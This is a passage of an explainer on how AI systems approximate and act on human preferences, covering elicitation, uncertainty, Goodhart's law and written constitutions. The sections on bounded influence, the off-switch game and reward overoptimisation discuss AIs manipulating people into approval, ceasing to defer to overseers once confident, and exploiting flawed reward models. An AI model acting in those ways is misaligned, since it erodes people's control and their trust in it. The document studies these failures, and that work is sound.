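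Yudkowsky's proposal has a similar problem with order. *CEV*, an online post, warns that coherence becomes harder the further we extrapolate people's wishes. A commenter on the post would make people's present wishes coherent before extrapolating them. An AI that serves one person must also choose whether to resolve their contradictions now, while they know little, or let them learn more first and risk ending up with several incompatible future selves.

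One reply is that an AI could simulate the person's reflection in several orders and rely only on the conclusions they all share. In the example, it would learn that the person must keep promises to their sister, friend and boss, and it would treat the case of strangers as unsettled. This seems sensible, but if a person's reflection can go in many directions, it may leave the AI with little to act on.

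### Losing what made the preferences worth having

Convergence isn't always reassuring either. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that it is very easy to reach equilibrium, for example by having very simple preferences or caring about nothing. He sees no reason why messy human preferences should lead to a simple equilibrium. If people with very different preferences all reached the same equilibrium, he would take that as a sign that the process had discarded much of the detail in their preferences.

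The formal model partly addresses this problem because it always measures faithfulness against the person's original commitments. Even a long series of small revisions lowers the faithfulness score if it erases those commitments, and someone who gave up all their views would get the lowest score. However, the score depends on how many original commitments the person keeps, not on how much each one matters. Giving up a view about a close friend lowers it no more than giving up one about table manners. Designers could give each commitment its own weight, but they would then need to measure the strength of the person's preferences, as Armstrong's method does.

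Yudkowsky answers that the person should decide which of their desires the extrapolation takes into account. Someone who values their eccentricities could ask the AI to preserve them. But this protects only what the person thinks to protect, or would think to protect after some reflection, and people may not notice a detail until it is gone.

### When the questioner steers the answer

An AI that helps someone reflect also influences what they conclude. The lottery experiments suggest this, since Herweg and colleagues presented the rules differently and got nearly the opposite result. A person talking to an AI would be easier to steer than a participant reading fixed instructions, because the AI could adapt each question to them. Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals reduce the problem by keeping each question short, but long reflection needs many questions.

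*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) concludes from decades of psychological research that eliciting a preference affects how it forms. For example, people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. This supports Armstrong's warning that a question can create a preference where none existed.

Since influence is unavoidable, Kanwal and Tran propose to limit it. In their model, the person's preferences and beliefs change over time, depending on what the AI does and how its designers have set up the interaction. The AI tries to improve the person's estimated well-being, subject to five constraints:

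- **Inner coherence:** it may not cause too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should not regret the outcome too much when they look back at the end.
- **Bounded influence:** it may not move the person's preferences too far from where they would otherwise have been.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it may not add to the factual errors behind the person's preferences.
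- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain it is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Kanwal and Tran call these "meta-preferences", although designers would impose them whether or not the person shares them.

Reflective endorsement would be risky by itself. The person's approval is a natural test of the result, but an AI could pass it by changing the person until they approved. Bounded influence is meant to prevent this. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the person's expected preferences with the AI and under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. The constraint requires

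Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t

Suppose we measure someone's preference for exercise over television from 0 to 1. It would stay at 0.5 without the assistant, but each daily conversation raises it by 0.01. After 30 days it is 0.8, and the daily distances from 0.5 add up to 4.65. Whether the assistant is allowed this much influence depends on B.

Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to slow the change, but as written it restricts how far the person has moved, not how fast. If δ_max is 0.2, the limit stops this gradual drift after 20 days but allows a jump of 0.2 in one conversation. To limit speed, the constraint would have to compare each day's distance with the previous day's.

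A stricter rule, from earlier work by Micah Carroll and colleagues, allows only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Kanwal and Tran object that this would often require the AI to do nothing. Their proposal is more permissive, but designers must still choose its distance measure, limits and baseline, and Kanwal and Tran haven't tested it on people.

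The baseline may be the hardest of these to choose. A baseline of minimal intervention makes sense for preventing manipulation, but Kanwal and Tran admit that it would also protect preferences produced by addiction or discrimination. For education, they suggest comparing the AI with a human tutor. When someone has no settled view, minimal intervention might leave them without one, so any view they formed with the AI's help would count as the AI's influence. The tutor baseline would allow this help, as long as the AI steered the person no more than a good tutor would.

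## Acting while the approximation is uncertain

Even after careful questioning, an AI may be left with several plausible accounts of what someone wants. If it acts only on the most plausible one, it ignores the chance that this account is wrong. It can instead give each candidate utility function a probability and consider them all when deciding what to do.

Suppose an assistant is considering a running club for someone who may care most about fitness, mainly want variety, or badly need quiet evenings at home. The assistant can take a bold action and sign them up for a year of runs on four evenings a week, or take a mild one and book a single trial session.

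| | Fitness (probability 0.6) | Variety (0.3) | Quiet evenings (0.1) | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold: a year's membership | 10 | 4 | −20 | 5.2 | 22 |
| Mild: one trial session | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4.1 | 6 |

The expected value weights each score by its probability, so the bold action is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 − 0.1 × 20 = 5.2. An assistant that maximises expected value signs the person up for the year. If it used minimax regret instead, it would choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. The bold action is 22 points worse than the mild one if the person needs quiet evenings, while the mild action is never more than 6 points worse than the bold one, so the assistant would book the trial session.

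Minimax regret ignores the probabilities. An AI using it would book the trial session even if the chance that the person needs quiet evenings were one in a million. This makes the AI cautious, but one far-fetched candidate can determine the choice, so designers have to decide which candidates to leave out. Expected value does depend on the probabilities. If the chance of quiet evenings rose from 1 in 10 to more than 1 in 7, with the other two candidates keeping their 2:1 ratio, the mild action would have the higher expected value.

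Both rules require the three utility functions to share a scale. Doubling the scores for quiet evenings would leave the preferences unchanged, but the bold action would then have an expected value of 3.2 and the mild one 4.3. Armstrong's method of adding preferences needs a common scale for the same reason.

### Learning from evidence

The assistant updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule, which multiplies each one by how likely the evidence would be if that candidate were right, then rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose the person turns down a run with a friend. The assistant estimates that they would do this 20% of the time if they cared most about fitness, 50% if they wanted variety and 90% if they needed quiet evenings. The new probabilities are about 0.33, 0.42 and 0.25. The bold action's expected value falls to 0 and the mild one's only to 3.9, so this one refusal changes the decision.

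These probabilities describe what the assistant doesn't know, so they are less suitable for a preference that is undefined. If an AI assigned a probability of one half to each of two utility functions for Sartre's student, it would be assuming that one of them was right and that enough evidence would reveal which. It might then keep asking him questions he couldn't answer.

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, compares assigning probabilities to complete rankings with using a single ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. He focuses mainly on conflicting ethical principles, but his results apply to any cycle. If someone prefers exercise to reading, reading to television and television to exercise, an AI that uses a single ranking must leave at least two of the three pairs unranked. If it left only one unranked, the ranking of that pair would follow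 from the other two by transitivity. An AI that uses probabilities must assign at least one of the three preferences a 1/3 or greater chance of being wrong, because every complete ranking contradicts at least one of them. For a cycle of n preferences, the minimum is 1/n.

Eckersley finds probabilities more convenient for deciding what to do, since an AI that can't rank its options may be unable to act. One of his rules is to take the action most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by some margin, and otherwise to ask for supervision. The bold action is best with probability 0.6 and the mild one with probability 0.4, so the lead is 0.2, and with a required margin of 0.3 the assistant would ask. But the rule doesn't depend on the stakes, so it would treat the bold action the same way if the possible loss were 2,000 instead of 20.

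An AI can also combine the two approaches. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* points out that an AI can use precise probabilities to learn about imprecise preferences. The AI would assign probabilities to the sets of utility functions a person might have, with each set representing preferences the person may have left unsettled.

### Choosing what to ask

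If the assistant could find out for certain which candidate was right, it would choose the bold action for fitness and the mild one otherwise. This is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.7 on average. If asking reduces that value by 1 because it takes up the person's time, asking first is worth 6.7, which is more than the 5.2 expected from the better action without asking. Asking would be worthwhile for any reduction below 7.7 − 5.2 = 2.5.

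A single yes-or-no question may be almost as good as full knowledge, or almost useless.

| Question | Gain in expected value | Uncertainty about the answer, in bits | Largest regret that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is fitness what matters most? | 2.5 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Is variety what matters most? | 0.3 | 0.88 | 6 |
| Do you need quiet evenings? | 2.2 | 0.47 | 1 |

Asking about fitness gains as much as full knowledge would, because the mild action is best under both of the other candidates. Asking about quiet evenings is worth about seven times as much as asking about variety, even though the assistant is much surer of the answer about quiet evenings. An AI that asked about whatever it was least sure of would ask about variety instead.

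The last column ranks the questions by another standard, which needs no probabilities. In regret-based elicitation, which the computer scientists Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier developed, an AI acts by minimax regret and asks questions to reduce the largest regret. Here it would also ask about fitness first. It would never ask about variety alone, because a "no" would leave the largest regret at 6.

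These gains assume reliable answers. Repeated comparisons of AI answers agree 68% of the time, which an accuracy of 80% would explain. If the person answers the question about fitness with that accuracy, its gain falls from 2.5 to 1.28, barely enough to justify asking.

Developers of chatbots can't list every candidate, so they need an approximate measure of uncertainty. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) start with an ordinary reward model and estimate how much the settings in its last layer could vary while still fitting the comparisons. This gives a range of possible scores for each answer. For the next question, the system draws scores at random from these ranges, picks an answer that looks best on that draw, and pairs it with a rival. The rival can be another strong answer, which helps find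 the best one, or the answer whose chance of losing to the first is most uncertain, which gives the model more information.

Cercola and colleagues tested the method on a standard mathematical function, whose values determined the outcome of each comparison. With two variables, it ended with 44% less error on average than an older Bayesian method that uses Gaussian processes. With ten variables, the older method ran out of memory after 650 questions, while theirs completed all 4,000. Giving equal weight to strong rivals and uncertain ones worked best. But people, unlike the function, get tired and change their minds, so these tests are weak evidence of how many questions a person would have to answer.

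### What harder decisions reveal

An AI can also learn without asking, by watching people make difficult decisions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) uses the example of an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the tests always gave a definite answer, every doctor would treat all the patients who were having heart attacks, and only them. We would learn nothing about how bad each doctor considers a missed heart attack compared with an unnecessary treatment.

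When the tests are inconclusive, the doctor's preferences matter. Let c be the harm of an unnecessary treatment and 1 − c the harm of a missed heart attack. The best policy is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If a doctor treats everyone whose risk is 20% or more and nobody whose risk is below 15%, then c is between 0.15 and 0.2, so the doctor considers a missed heart attack between 4 and 5.7 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

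Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions needed to estimate c to within ε is proportional to 1/(p·ε), where p measures how common cases near the threshold are. Halving the error therefore takes twice as many decisions, and if no cases fall near the threshold, no amount of data is enough. They also show that an observer can sometimes recover c exactly even when the doctor decides imperfectly, for instance because the doctor ignores some test results.

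The result assumes that the observer knows the same probabilities as the doctor and that the doctor always applies the same threshold. It concerns decisions that are hard because the facts are uncertain. When people are instead torn between values or nearly indifferent, their answers can change from day to day, so an assistant that asked only the hardest questions could collect its least reliable data.

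### Letting a person switch the AI off

In the off-switch game, devised by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an AI can carry out a plan, drop it, or propose it to a person who can switch the AI off. The AI aims only to do what is best for that person, but it may not know what that is.

Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to sign the person up for the year's membership. Dropping the idea is worth 0, and signing them up immediately is worth 5.2. A person who always decides correctly will accept if they want fitness or variety and refuse if they need quiet evenings, so deferring to them is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.2.

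If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever candidate is right, deferring is worth 7.2(1 − e) − 2e, which is more than 5.2 only if e is below about 22%. If the assistant were certain that the person wanted fitness, acting would be worth 10 and deferring 10(1 − e), so any chance of a mistake would make deferring the worse choice.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, published in December 2025, proves that this pattern is general. In its version, the AI first learns about a person from comparisons the person has made, and the person makes mistakes more often when two options are similar in value.

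| | AI certain of the person's utilities | AI uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person always decides correctly | Deferring is as good as the better of the other two actions | Deferring is always optimal |
| Person sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the amounts of error and uncertainty |

If an AI knows for certain which of two options is better, deferring to a person who sometimes errs lowers the expected value of the outcome, because the person will sometimes pick the worse option. An uncertain AI gains something from deferring, because the person's decision provides information that the AI lacks.

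We can see how much uncertainty is necessary by writing m for the plan's expected advantage over dropping it and q for the standard deviation of the AI's beliefs about that advantage. The person perceives each option's value with a random error of standard deviation σ. Acting is worth m, and deferring is worth

m·Φ(m/S) + (q²/S)·φ(m/S), where S = √(q² + 2σ²)

Here Φ is the normal probability used earlier, and φ is the height of the normal curve. If m and σ are both 1, acting is worth 1. Deferring is worth 0.76 when q is 0, 0.91 when q is 1, and 1.26 when q is 2. The AI will therefore defer to someone who errs only if it is uncertain enough.

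The paper confirms this with 1,000 simulations of an AI learning from 30 noisy comparisons. An AI that kept only its single best estimate of the utilities never deferred. AIs that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and even rough approximations led to similar decisions. This matters for chatbots because an ordinary reward model also gives only a single estimate.

If communicating is a burden to the person, an AI that is certain of their preferences won't defer to them, even if they never err. The paper concludes that people who want to stay in control shouldn't penalise an AI for consulting them. An AI that does consult people, but suggests whatever they are most likely to accept, may propose a tiny improvement when a large one is available. Companies that charge by use could profit from the many rounds of suggestions that follow.

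Garber and colleagues found that the guarantee can fail when the AI and the person have different beliefs about the world, even if they want the same things. The paper discusses this objection but leaves the case to future work. An AI that is certain of its estimates will also stop deferring to people who look error-prone only because developers forced them to choose between options they can't compare.

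Deferring also becomes less attractive as the AI learns. If evidence lowered the chance of quiet evenings to 1% and left fitness and variety at 66% and 33%, deferring would be better than acting only if the person erred less than about 2.5% of the time. Deferring less is reasonable if the AI has learned the truth, but an AI that has become confident in a mistake will stop deferring at the same point.

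### When no candidate is right

The person in the earlier example prefers exercise to reading but thinks of exercising on only one evening in five. Suppose the AI considers two hypotheses, that the person prefers reading or that they prefer exercise, and assumes under each that they choose the preferred activity 80% of the time. Neither hypothesis allows for forgetting. Each evening of reading multiplies the odds in favour of reading by 4, and each evening of exercise divides them by 4. If the odds start even, then after ten evenings, eight of them spent reading, they are 4⁶ to 1, or about 4,000 to 1. After 20 evenings in the same proportion, they are nearly 17 million to 1, so the extra data has only made the AI more confident in the wrong answer.

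An AI can also become overconfident about a person who has no settled preference and picks each activity half the time. After 100 evenings, one activity is typically ahead by about eight choices, which gives odds of about 65,000 to 1 that the person prefers it. A few months later, the AI could be equally confident of the opposite. It can't conclude that the preference is undefined unless its designers included that possibility.

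Statisticians use the term "realizability" for the assumption that one of the candidates is right. Designers can add more candidates, including different kinds of error, but they can't be sure the right one is among them.

### Whether uncertainty defeats Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is often summarised as saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the failure as using a metric so heavily that further optimisation is useless or harmful. An AI that maximises an approximation of someone's preferences could fail in this way. Researchers disagree about whether the AI can avoid this by accounting for its uncertainty about those preferences.

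The mildest form of the problem arises from ordinary errors. Suppose an assistant estimates the value of ten plans. Their true values average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and its errors also have a standard deviation of 2. The plan with the highest estimate will have an estimated value of 9.4 on average but a true value of only 7.2, because choosing the highest estimate tends to select an overrated plan. An assistant that knows these figures can correct for the errors by halving each estimate's distance from 5. Its estimate for the chosen plan will then average 7.2, the same as the plan's true value on average.

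*AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart*, from a 2023 research programme, proves that this works in general if the AI's beliefs about its errors are correct. The correction can also change which option the AI picks. In one example, some options have much larger errors than others, and the AI can't tell which. A very high score is then probably due to a large error, so an AI with correct beliefs prefers a modest score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise proves that the danger depends on how common extreme errors are. If the gap between the goal and the measure has a long tail, pursuing the measure can make things worse by the standard of the goal.

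Armstrong argued that if designers properly account for all their uncertainty about the utility function, no Goodhart problem remains. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski replied that a weighted average of several slightly wrong utility functions is also slightly wrong. It may withstand more optimisation, but he sees no reason to think it won't eventually fail.

Demski also doubts that uncertainty makes an AI hedge. Suppose every candidate scores outcomes from 0 to 1 and the right one has a weight of 0.4. An outcome that scores 0 on the right candidate and 1 on all the others gets 0.6 overall, while an outcome that scores 1 on the right candidate and 0 on the others gets 0.4. Only a weight above one half guarantees that the AI will give the right candidate any consideration. An example in the discussion under his post is an AI that is equally unsure whether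 to make paperclips or staples. If an object that serves as both takes more than twice the material, the AI does better on average by making only paperclips or only staples.

Armstrong answered that this holds only if value rises in proportion to resources. Suppose each candidate's score is the square root of its share of the resources, so the first few units add the most. An AI with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on two such candidates gives the less likely one about 31% of the resources, and that candidate reaches 55% of its best possible score. If the scores were proportional to the shares, the less likely candidate would get nothing. Armstrong thinks human values do involve steep losses when something important is missing, and that an AI needs to be told this. In his view, if we expect a terrible result from maximising the average, we probably know something about our preferences that we left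 out of the candidates.

Armstrong and Demski also disagree about realizability, the assumption that the right utility function is among the candidates the AI considers. Armstrong argues that it must be if there are enough candidates, because his method constructs the utility function and the right one is whatever the construction produces. Demski would rather use methods that don't assume this, since people don't exactly have utility functions and a practical AI may not be able to consider so many candidates. He accepted that candidates learned from the same data will often agree, which should make it harder for an action to score well on most of them but terribly on the right one, but he wasn't sure this would be enough.

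The formal results support Armstrong's claim that correct beliefs remove the predictable disappointment, although an individual choice can still turn out badly. They also support the point in *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart* that a real AI has only an estimate of those beliefs. When it maximises expected value according to that estimate, it is again maximising an approximation, and Goodhart's law can apply again. Adding beliefs about how wrong its beliefs are would not solve this, because those would be estimates too. The estimate is also likely to be worst where it matters most, because the actions that look best are often unlike anything the designers have data on.

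This is a reason to limit how hard an AI optimises, even if it tracks its uncertainty well. A quantiliser, for example, picks at random from the best-looking 10% of ordinary actions instead of always taking the top one. It gives up some value when the estimates are right, but it is less likely to choose the rare action that looks excellent only because of an error. Demski likes that designers can safely narrow the 10% as they become more certain of the utility function. But their certainty has to be justified, and the AI that misread a forgetful person was nearly certain after ten evenings.

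## What is lost when an approximation is made tractable

A more detailed model of a person can help an AI make fewer mistakes about them, but it needs more computation, more data and more of the person's time. Beyond a certain point, adding detail also makes the model worse at predicting the person's choices. Designers therefore have to decide which details to leave out.

### Computing the closest ranking

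Checking every ranking, as we did for three activities, soon becomes impossible. Three activities have 6 rankings, ten have 3,628,800, and 20 have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A program can save work by building the ranking from the top. The best order for the activities at the top doesn't depend on the order of those below, so the program can find the best order for each small group of activities and reuse it for larger groups. Ten activities form 1,024 groups, and 20 form about a million. But each further activity doubles the number of groups, so 50 activities form about 10¹⁵.

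No known method avoids this kind of growth in every case. One change to a ranking can break several cycles at once, so a program can't repair each cycle separately and expect to make the fewest changes. The problem is NP-hard, which means that a method that solved every case quickly could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

The problem is hard even with few rankings to reconcile. Peters (2026) proves in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* that finding the ranking closest to three complete rankings is NP-hard, which settles a question that had been open for 25 years. With two rankings it is easy, because either of them is already a closest ranking. Peters writes about voters, but the same calculation applies when an assistant has to combine one person's rankings from three different moods. Checking an answer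 can be hard too. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) explains that a better ranking proves that a proposed one isn't the closest. There may be no comparably short proof that a ranking is the closest.

An AI can settle for a ranking that is not quite the closest to the preferences it is given. *Learning to Predict Combinatorial Structures* (2009) lists what fast methods guarantee when they combine complete rankings. If the closest ranking overturns 100 comparisons, one method overturns at most 160, and another, which makes some random choices, at most about 157 on average. A 2007 method can get as close to 100 as we like, but takes longer the closer we want to get.

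These guarantees weaken when some comparisons have far more weight than others or are missing. *Kernels for Feedback Arc Set In Tournaments* (2009) notes that when the person has compared every pair, a method can get arbitrarily close only if no comparison has vastly more weight than the others. Most people have compared only a tiny fraction of the pairs that might matter to an assistant, and when pairs are missing, there may be no useful guarantee at all. *The Strong Maximum Circulation Algorithm* (2023) cites a proof that, if the widely studied Unique Games Conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee a result within any fixed multiple of the best total.

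A guarantee about the number of overturned comparisons also does little to constrain the order itself. When television was chosen over exercise on nine evenings instead of one, the ranking that put exercise last needed 9 swaps and the one that put it first needed 10. A method guaranteed to stay within 12% of the lowest total could return either.

The problem is much easier for people who rarely contradict themselves. *Kernels for Feedback Arc Set In Tournaments* shows that if a ranking has to overturn only k comparisons, a program can quickly reduce the problem to slightly more than 2k options, however many there were at first. If someone has compared every pair of 1,000 films and a ranking has to overturn only ten of those comparisons, about 20 films remain, and an ordinary computer can find the best ranking exactly. Computation is therefore a serious obstacle mainly for people with many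 contradictions, whose preferences a single ranking describes poorly anyway.

### How many questions a richer model needs

Suppose an assistant wants to learn someone's preferences about 100 films by asking them to compare two at a time. If it assumes they have a single ranking, each answer can at best halve the number of rankings still possible, so it needs at least 525 comparisons. If it allows for cycles of any kind, it can't infer any comparison from the others and has to ask about all 4,950 pairs. If the person has three moods with a ranking for each, it needs at least 1,575 comparisons and has to know which mood they are in when they answer.

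Mistakes in people's answers add to the number of questions needed. If someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority answer over five repetitions of a question will be their usual one 94% of the time. This modest improvement in accuracy takes five times as many questions.

An AI can ask fewer questions if it describes the options by their features. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini, 2015) gives the example of a house buyer who wants a safe area, a short distance to the kindergarten, a metro station within walking distance, and a garden if there are no parks nearby. The paper's model gives each condition a weight and recommends the house with the highest total. A model that treats the request's nine conditions separately has nine weights to learn, but it can't represent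 the wish for a garden, because that depends on whether there is a park. Also allowing combinations of two or three conditions raises the number of weights to 129.

Campigotto and colleagues keep the number of questions manageable by assuming that only a few possible combinations matter to any one person. Their method favours models in which most weights are zero. This is reasonable for a house buyer, but it makes real preferences that rarely come up harder to learn. If the buyer would hate living near a busy road only when they work night shifts, the assistant would probably leave this preference out of its model until it had seen several examples.

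### What people can answer reliably

Campigotto and colleagues consider it impractical to ask people directly for the rules behind their choices. People often discover what they want only when they see actual options, and a complete statement of their preferences would take more time and effort than they can spare. They recommend asking people to compare two options, with no more than a few seconds between questions.

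*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that comparisons can work better than rubrics (lists of criteria that earn or lose points), at least for judging complicated work. Practising lawyers evaluated documents that an AI model had written for 30 legal tasks, each document at one of three intended levels of quality. The lawyers compared some documents in pairs and judged others with a rubric.

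| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Correlation with the intended order (1 is perfect, 0 is none) | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| How often single judgements favoured the better document | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per judgement, in minutes | 1.92 | 4.73 |

Comparisons recovered the intended order much better and took less than half the time. A single comparison was still wrong fairly often, so most of the accuracy came from combining many of them. Yang and colleagues value the lawyers' total time at about $48,500, although many worked for free.

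Part of the advantage of comparisons was associated with document length, so the lawyers may sometimes have been responding to length rather than quality. The intended order also came from the instructions given to the AI model, which may not match what a client would want. Comparisons also don't record the reasons behind them. A reader can check a rubric line by line, but 1,530 comparisons show only which documents the lawyers preferred.

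### What each kind of model leaves out

The models described so far need similar amounts of storage, but they lose different things.

| Approximation | Size for 100 options | What it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| One score per option | 100 numbers | Cycles and gaps |
| Three scores, kept separate | 300 numbers | Cycles, and how to settle a conflict between the scores |
| One score plus a cyclic part with two numbers | 300 numbers | Whether a 50% prediction means indifference, conflict or changing moods |
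| Written principles | About 30 sentences | How to settle conflicts, and anything nobody has put into words |

If a designer adds several scores together, the result is a single score again, so it can't express cycles or gaps either. Huang and colleagues make this point about reward models that score answers on several qualities and then combine them.

Simplifying an approximation to make it tractable sometimes loses very little. *SpeechCritic* (2026) describes an AI system for judging speech, developed using people's comparisons of pairs of recordings. People compared each pair on five qualities and said which recording they preferred overall. Adding the five results with equal weights predicted the overall preference with 93.0% accuracy in one set of comparisons and 82.6% in another, where people agreed with each other less. A simple sum therefore seems to work better when people's preferences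 conflict less. The predictions were also of the majority's preference, which is usually more regular than one person's.

### Compressing choices into written principles

A list of written principles is the most drastic simplification of the four, but the only one that an ordinary person can read and correct. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to produce such lists, called constitutions. An AI model reads pairs of chatbot answers together with people's choices between them, and proposes principles that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method then groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and tests how well each predicts the recorded choices. The best predictors become the constitution. To check the constitution, another AI model uses it to predict choices.

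AI judges tend to share common human preferences even without being given any principles, so accurate predictions don't prove that the principles helped. To test whether they did, Findeis and colleagues reversed every choice in one dataset. A judge with no constitution, or list of principles, then agreed with only 27% of the choices, while a judge with a constitution derived from 65 comparisons agreed with 66%. In a larger version with 324 comparisons, the figures were 34% and 61%. The constitutions therefore did contain information about the choices, but the judges using them still disagreed with more than a third of those choices.

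They also wrote a personal constitution of three principles for each of two users. Each constitution helped to predict that user's choices but not the other's. The users had only 9 and 12 recorded choices, which left none for testing, so the principles might not have predicted the users' later choices.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested the method more widely, on three datasets with six sets of AI models. Constitutions of up to 30 principles predicted 64.5% of new choices, against 50% for guessing. Rewriting the weaker principles raised this only to 65.5%. Some of the remaining errors probably come from inconsistency that no model could predict. If people give their usual answer four times out of five, as the repeated comparisons of AI answers suggested, a model that always predicted the usual answer would be right only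 80% of the time.

The constitutions left much undecided. Clifford and colleagues gave the same principles to an AI judge and to a simple rule that predicted whichever answer most of the applicable principles favoured. The two made the same prediction only 73% of the time. If one principle favours short answers and another favours thorough ones, a list doesn't rank them, so the judge has to decide. The meaning of a single principle also depended on which model read it. When two AI models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 73% of the time, compared with 81% when the same model judged twice.

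Designers could write down how to settle conflicts between principles, but this quickly makes the list longer. One option is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the principles. Clifford and colleagues prove that a flowchart that exactly reproduces a majority vote among an odd number d of principles needs at least 2^((d − 1)/2) endpoints. For 31 principles, that is at least 32,768 endpoints, although the voting rule fits in one sentence. Whether a description is simple therefore depends on the form designers choose for it.

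*Auto-Rubric* (2025) is more optimistic. It reports that new principles quickly stop adding information and that 1.5% of the data is enough to learn the principles, and concludes that a compact set of principles governs human preferences. But new principles may also stop adding information because the method has found everything it can express in short sentences, and the rest of what people want doesn't fit that form. The lawyers' results favour this explanation, since their comparisons contained information about quality that the rubrics missed.

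A compact list can also record a bias as if it were a value. In the dataset that Findeis and colleagues reversed, the original choices favoured answers with numbered lists in 73% of the cases where that principle applied. A constitution might therefore include "prefer numbered lists", although few people would call this one of their values. The person can see that sentence and delete it, whereas a reward model would spread the same preference across millions of parameters.

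### When a closer fit makes worse predictions

A model can fit a person's recorded answers better but describe their preferences less well. Suppose someone answering questions with two options gives their usual answer 80% of the time. A model that memorises every recorded answer fits the record perfectly, but correctly predicts only 68% of their answers when they are asked the same questions again. A model of their usual answers fits 80% of the record and correctly predicts 80% of the new answers. The first model is less accurate because it reproduces their slips as well as their preferences, which statisticians call overfitting.

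Clifford and colleagues' results show the same pattern. They chose the principles whose majority vote best fitted the training data, and that vote matched 69.5% of the training choices but only 60.7% of new ones. The AI judge matched fewer of the training choices (66.4%) but more of the new ones (64.5%). Extra flexibility didn't help in *SpeechCritic* either, where a model that weighted each of the five qualities separately reached 92.1%, slightly less than the model with equal weights. When Huang and colleagues doubled the size of the cyclic part of their hybrid model, its average benchmark score fell by 0.51 percentage points with one language model and 0.28 with another. These last differences are too small to show that the larger models were worse, but they give no reason to add the extra detail.

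When an AI acts for someone, the period it learns from matters as much as the size of the model. Armstrong's agenda constructs a utility function from a person's preferences at about one moment. He notes that a short period makes the result fit passing urges, while a longer one leaves more time for the person's values to drift or for someone to manipulate them. An assistant that learned only from one evening of watching television would plan television every night, while one that averaged over ten years would keep recommending the person's old hobbies.

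Simplifying to avoid overfitting is also risky, because a preference that appears only once may still be real. A patient who refused a treatment once may not have been offered it again. Testing a model on new choices will show whether it has copied too many of people's mistakes, but will hardly show that it has lost a preference that matters once in a thousand decisions.

### A small average error and a large loss

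Tests like these measure how often a model is right about typical cases. But an AI that uses the model to choose an action looks for the one with the highest score, which may be an atypical action that the model greatly overestimates.

Suppose an assistant uses a model of human preferences to score 1,000 plans from 0 to 1. The model correctly scores 999 of them at 0.5, but it gives the last plan a 1 when that plan is harmful and worth 0. The average error is only 0.001. Picking a plan at random would almost never select the harmful one, but an assistant that picks the highest score will choose it every time, with a regret of 0.5.

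In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2024) prove that a small enough average error guarantees low regret if the training data give some weight to every action in every situation. But they also prove that for any fixed average error, however small, there are realistic sets of training data for which regret can still be high. This happens when a bad way of acting is so rare in the data that errors about it barely affect the average.

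We can see how strict the guarantee is in the simple case of choosing one plan. Let ε be the average error on the data and p the share of the data that covers the rarest plan. The AI goes wrong only if it overrates the plan it picks, underrates the best plan, or both, and these two errors can add up to at most ε/p. So

regret ≤ ε / p

With 1,000 equally common plans, p is 0.001. An average error of 0.001 then guarantees only that the regret is at most 1, which we already knew. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, the average error would have to be 0.0001 or less. With a million plans, it would have to be a thousand times smaller. A chatbot has far more possible answers than that, so developers can't rely on this guarantee.

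Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained AI close to how it behaved before. Fluri and colleagues show that this doesn't remove the problem in general. In the example, suppose the assistant originally picked each plan equally often. The usual penalty makes it pick a plan in proportion to exp(score/λ), where a larger λ means a stronger penalty. It then picks the harmful plan 13% of the time when λ = 0.1 and 96% of the time when λ = 0.05. A strong enough penalty makes the harmful plan rare again, but it also stops the assistant from improving much on its original behaviour.

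Experiments show the same effect in language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As the researchers optimised a chatbot's answers more strongly for a smaller model's score, the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Smaller models did better when they had more parameters or more training data. The large model was only a stand-in for people, but using it let the researchers measure how much was lost by optimising for an imitation, which is usually impossible.

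### Whether a poor approximation can still be safe

Armstrong's claim that a utility function far from his ideal could still avoid terrible outcomes depends on which errors it contains.

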